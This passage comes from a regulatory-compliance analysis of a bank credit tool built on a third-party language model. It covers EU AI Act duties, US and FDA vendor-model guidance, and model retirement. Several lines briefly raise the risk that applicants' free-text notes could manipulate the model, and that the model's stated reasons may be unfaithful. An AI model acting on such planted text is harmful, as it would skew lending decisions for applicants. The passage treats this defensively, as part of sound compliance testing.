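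The second reading seems better, because the first would bar almost everyone from building a high-risk system on another company's model, and the rest of the Act expects people to build such systems. Still, no court appears to have settled the question. A developer who fine-tunes the model on old loan files clearly can't rely on paragraph 6 for those files and has to examine them for past prejudice.

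A developer testing for bias might want to use applicants' real ethnicity to check whether the tool treats ethnic groups differently, but data protection law restricts this. The new Article 4a allows it exceptionally, if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It also requires that no other party receives or gains access to the sensitive data. Sending an applicant's recorded ethnicity to a model provider's API seems to break that condition.

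The developer can avoid the problem by putting invented names and details into otherwise identical files, as in the paired tests described earlier. Alternatively, it can send the files as the tool normally would, keep the record of ethnicity on its own computers, and compare the decisions by group. The second method still has to meet the other conditions of Article 4a, including deleting the data when the work is done.

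### How US bank supervisors treat vendor models

Banks have used other companies' models for decades, often without seeing the code. From 2011, the main US text on this was a supervisory letter known as SR 11-7, which called on banks to validate vendor models as well as their own. Where a bank couldn't see how a model worked, SR 11-7 called for more reliance on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and recording what happens to the outputs) and on comparison with other models. It also called for a plan in case the vendor stopped supporting the model.

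The Federal Reserve's shorter *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the new version streamlines the expectations for vendor models and adds a disclaimer that departing from the guidance may not by itself lead to supervisory criticism.

The new text still treats secrecy as a difficulty for banks to manage, not a reason to avoid opaque products. It describes sound practice as understanding a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and then monitoring whether it stays accurate and fit for its purpose. An API customer can measure performance thoroughly, but will learn only a little about design from the documentation, and much less about development data.

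However, the guidance excludes generative AI because the technology is new and changing fast. It also excludes software that simply applies fixed rules. Both exclusions would apply to a credit tool in which a language model extracts facts and code applies the bank's rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use generative AI.

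The OCC closed part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for bank examiners. Despite its title, the framework covers normal business uses and lists credit decisions first. Its headings include vendor risk, testing, performance monitoring, documentation and independent challenge. A US bank that bought the credit tool should expect questions on all of these, although examiners have had only a month to develop any practice.

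The Federal Reserve's guidance has no force in the EU, but its idea of "effective challenge" would improve an EU file. In an effective challenge, competent people try to find fault with the model, and they are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes. Self-assessment under the AI Act has no equivalent. The developer could pay an outside tester to spend a week trying to refute the file, and include the tester's report whatever the findings.

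Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened later. If a bank's tool approves 2,000 loans and 60 borrowers default, the default rate is 3%, with a margin of error of about 0.75 percentage points. This rate is much better evidence of accuracy than agreement with past decisions, which may have been wrong. But it leaves out everyone the tool refused, because nobody finds out whether they would have repaid. The bank could learn this only by lending to a small random sample of the applicants the tool declines and accepting the losses.

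### How the FDA treats outside software in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical devices that contain software the manufacturer didn't write. In its August 2023 guidance on off-the-shelf software, the FDA says that a manufacturer that uses such software gives up control over its development but stays responsible for the safety of the device. For the riskier devices, the FDA expects evidence that the supplier developed the software properly, which may mean auditing the supplier. If the supplier won't allow an audit and the risk remains high after other precautions, the software may not be suitable for the device.

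The FDA's guidance is understandably stricter than the bank guidance, because a patient may not recover from a missed diagnosis, whereas a bank can reverse a wrong refusal. But the FDA did not write it for language models behind an API, whose suppliers are far less likely to let each device maker examine their development process.

The FDA also lets manufacturers get planned changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the tests each one must pass, and the effect on the device's benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. According to the final guidance of December 2024, the changes should be specific enough to verify. A plan to switch to whichever model comes next would probably be too vague, so a manufacturer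 would have a better chance of authorisation if it named the successor and set fixed test limits.

### The credit tool's file

The table collects the evidence from the earlier sections. It applies when the tool calls the model without modifying it and a credit officer reviews refusals.

| Duty | Evidence obtainable from outside | Gap left | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Failures that the developer's tests provoke | Failures known only to the model provider | A list of known failure modes, and an outside tester |
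| Data (Article 10) | Make-up and quality of the test files | The foundation model's training data | Guidance that only test data counts here, or details from the provider |
| Records (Article 12) | Input, output and requested version for each decision | Filters, routing and hidden instructions | The provider's record of the configuration |
| Instructions for the bank (Article 13) | Measured error and flip rates, and a list of untested groups | Limitations that loan files don't reveal | Fuller documentation |
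| Human oversight (Article 14) | How many planted errors the officers catch | Their attention on an ordinary busy day | Planted errors during live use, with safeguards for applicants |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Extraction errors, and defaults among approved loans | Whether refused applicants would have repaid | A small random sample of loans to them |
| Robustness (Article 15) | Flip rates with upper limits | New kinds of file, and later changes to the model | Range checks in code, weekly tests and notice of changes |
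| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Results of attempted manipulation | Attacks that nobody tried | Keeping free-text notes away from the model |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Written procedures that follow EN 18286 | The supplier's own procedures | A certificate or an audit |
| Reasons for applicants | Paired tests of what changes a decision | Influences that the model's stated reasons omit | Fixed rules for every refusal |
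| Monitoring (Article 72) | Weekly runs, complaints and corrected decisions | Faults that start and end between checks | Smaller daily samples |

The developer can close several of these gaps alone, including those for cybersecurity and giving reasons, by limiting what the model does. To close the gaps for records and known failure modes, the developer needs the model provider's cooperation, and closing the gap for data may require a court or the Commission.

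Each row should also have a limit, a date and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk. For robustness, an entry might read: "No decision changed in 3,000 independent files when we reordered the documents, using the median of five runs. The upper limit on the rate of changed decisions is 0.1%. The model version and settings are attached. We did not test files longer than 60 pages, and the tool sends these to an officer." A regulator can check every part of that entry, unlike a claim that "the tool showed excellent robustness".

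### If the provider retires the model after six months

Suppose the developer finishes its assessment in January 2028, and the model provider retires the model in July. The developer then has to move the tool to a new model and decide whether the change is a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after the sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements. A change to the tool's intended purpose also counts. Replacing the component that reads every file could easily affect compliance. The developer's best protection is therefore to plan the replacement in the first assessment, with tests and limits that the new model must meet.

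Such a plan may not be enough. Article 43(4) expressly exempts planned changes for systems that keep learning after their sale, and the credit tool does not keep learning. But the definition has no such restriction, and Annex IV requires every developer to describe any planned changes. The plan will probably be enough if it is detailed, but probably not if it only warns that models may change.

In the six months it has, the developer could proceed like this:

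1. Run 3,000 old files five times each on both models while both are available, and keep the most frequent decision. At $0.08 per call, this costs $2,400.
2. Give credit officers every file on which the two models differ, without telling them which model made which decision. If the models differ on 4% of files, that is 120 files.
3. Count how often the officers prefer each model's decision. If they prefer the new one 75 times and the old one 45 times, McNemar's test gives (75 − 45)²/120 = 7.5, which would occur by chance less than once in a hundred tests.
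4. Look separately at the 45 files where the new model did worse. If 20 of them come from self-employed applicants, the better average hides a new problem.
5. Repeat the tests of robustness, manipulation and explanations, and compare the results with the limits in the plan.

If the new model misses any limit, the developer should treat the change as a substantial modification and carry out a new assessment. For the credit tool this is tedious but feasible, because the developer doesn't have to wait for a notified body. For a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment, a model available for only six months is probably unusable.

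Silent updates raise the same legal question but are harder to handle, because the developer can't plan for a change it doesn't know about. If the weekly checks raise an alarm and the new behaviour breaks one of the limits, the tool arguably needs a new assessment, even though someone else made the update. Until that is done, the bank's officers would have to decide the applications themselves. Article 17 requires the quality management system to cover security of supply, so the file should show that the bank can work this way for a few weeks.

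Model retirement also weakens an exemption for older products. Under the amended Article 111, a system on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. A credit tool relies mainly on its model, so replacing the model looks like a significant change. Leading models seldom stay available for long. AWS, for example, promises Claude Fable 5.1 only until September 2027. A developer who launches an API product before the deadline would therefore probably keep the exemption only until the first change of model after it.

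### If the model provider refuses all information

In the second case, the model provider sells access but answers no questions, supplies no documents beyond its public web pages and won't sign anything specific to the credit tool.

The refusal may break the law, but the two relevant duties apply from different dates. The duty to document general-purpose models under Article 53 is already enforceable, so the developer can complain under it now. The duty to sign a written agreement under Article 25(4) applies to credit tools only from December 2027. Breaching it will then carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, because the European Union added breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the list of offences that carry such fines. For a model provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

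A fine doesn't put the missing information into the developer's file, however. Nor does the supplier's breach excuse the developer, whose own duties don't depend on whether the supplier cooperates. Whether the remaining evidence is enough depends on what the tool does:

- If the model makes the whole decision and writes the reasons, the evidence is almost certainly not enough. Nobody can say what it is known to get wrong, when it changes, or what its reasons leave out.
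- If the model recommends and an officer decides, the answer depends on how many of the model's errors the officer really catches. Planted errors can measure this, but a bank that has bought the tool to save time will be tempted to let officers hurry.
- If the model only extracts figures and code applies the bank's rules, the file might be enough. An officer can compare each figure with the document it came from, and the applicant can correct a mistake. The developer needs to know much less about a model when others can check everything it produces.

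Data protection law may rule out the tool sooner. If the model provider refuses even the audit terms that the GDPR requires for processing applicants' data, the bank can't lawfully send it that data, however well the tool performs.

### An open-weight model, or no model

Switching to an open-weight model makes sense when the missing evidence concerns the service around the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can record the exact configuration behind each decision and rerun a disputed case years later. No one can add a filter or hidden instruction without the developer's knowledge. The developer can also give an auditor white-box access without asking anyone for permission.

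The maker of an open-weight model may not publish its training data either. Article 53(2) also exempts the providers of many free and open-source models from the duty to supply documentation to downstream developers, so the developer may receive less documentation than before. Having the weights doesn't make the model's stated reasons faithful or prove that no free-text note can manipulate it. The developer also takes over the host's work, including security and choosing how to compress the model, and has to repeat its tests on the new setup.

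Some uses should not go ahead with either kind of model. The bank should not use a tool that reads applicants' free-text notes, refuses loans without human review and explains each refusal in the model's own words, because no current evidence would support the necessary claims. The same goes for a medical tool whose mistakes nobody would notice in time.

The bank can drop only part of the use. It might hand only the refusals to fixed rules or a person, replace the model with a conventional scoring method like the one AlMarri and colleagues tested, or use the language model only to summarise documents for an officer who has the originals open.

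A tool can still be high-risk even if the model plays a smaller role in it. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but never systems that profile people, and automated assessment of someone's finances is a standard example of profiling. A tool that turns extracted figures into a credit decision would probably still count as high-risk, though its file would be much easier to write.
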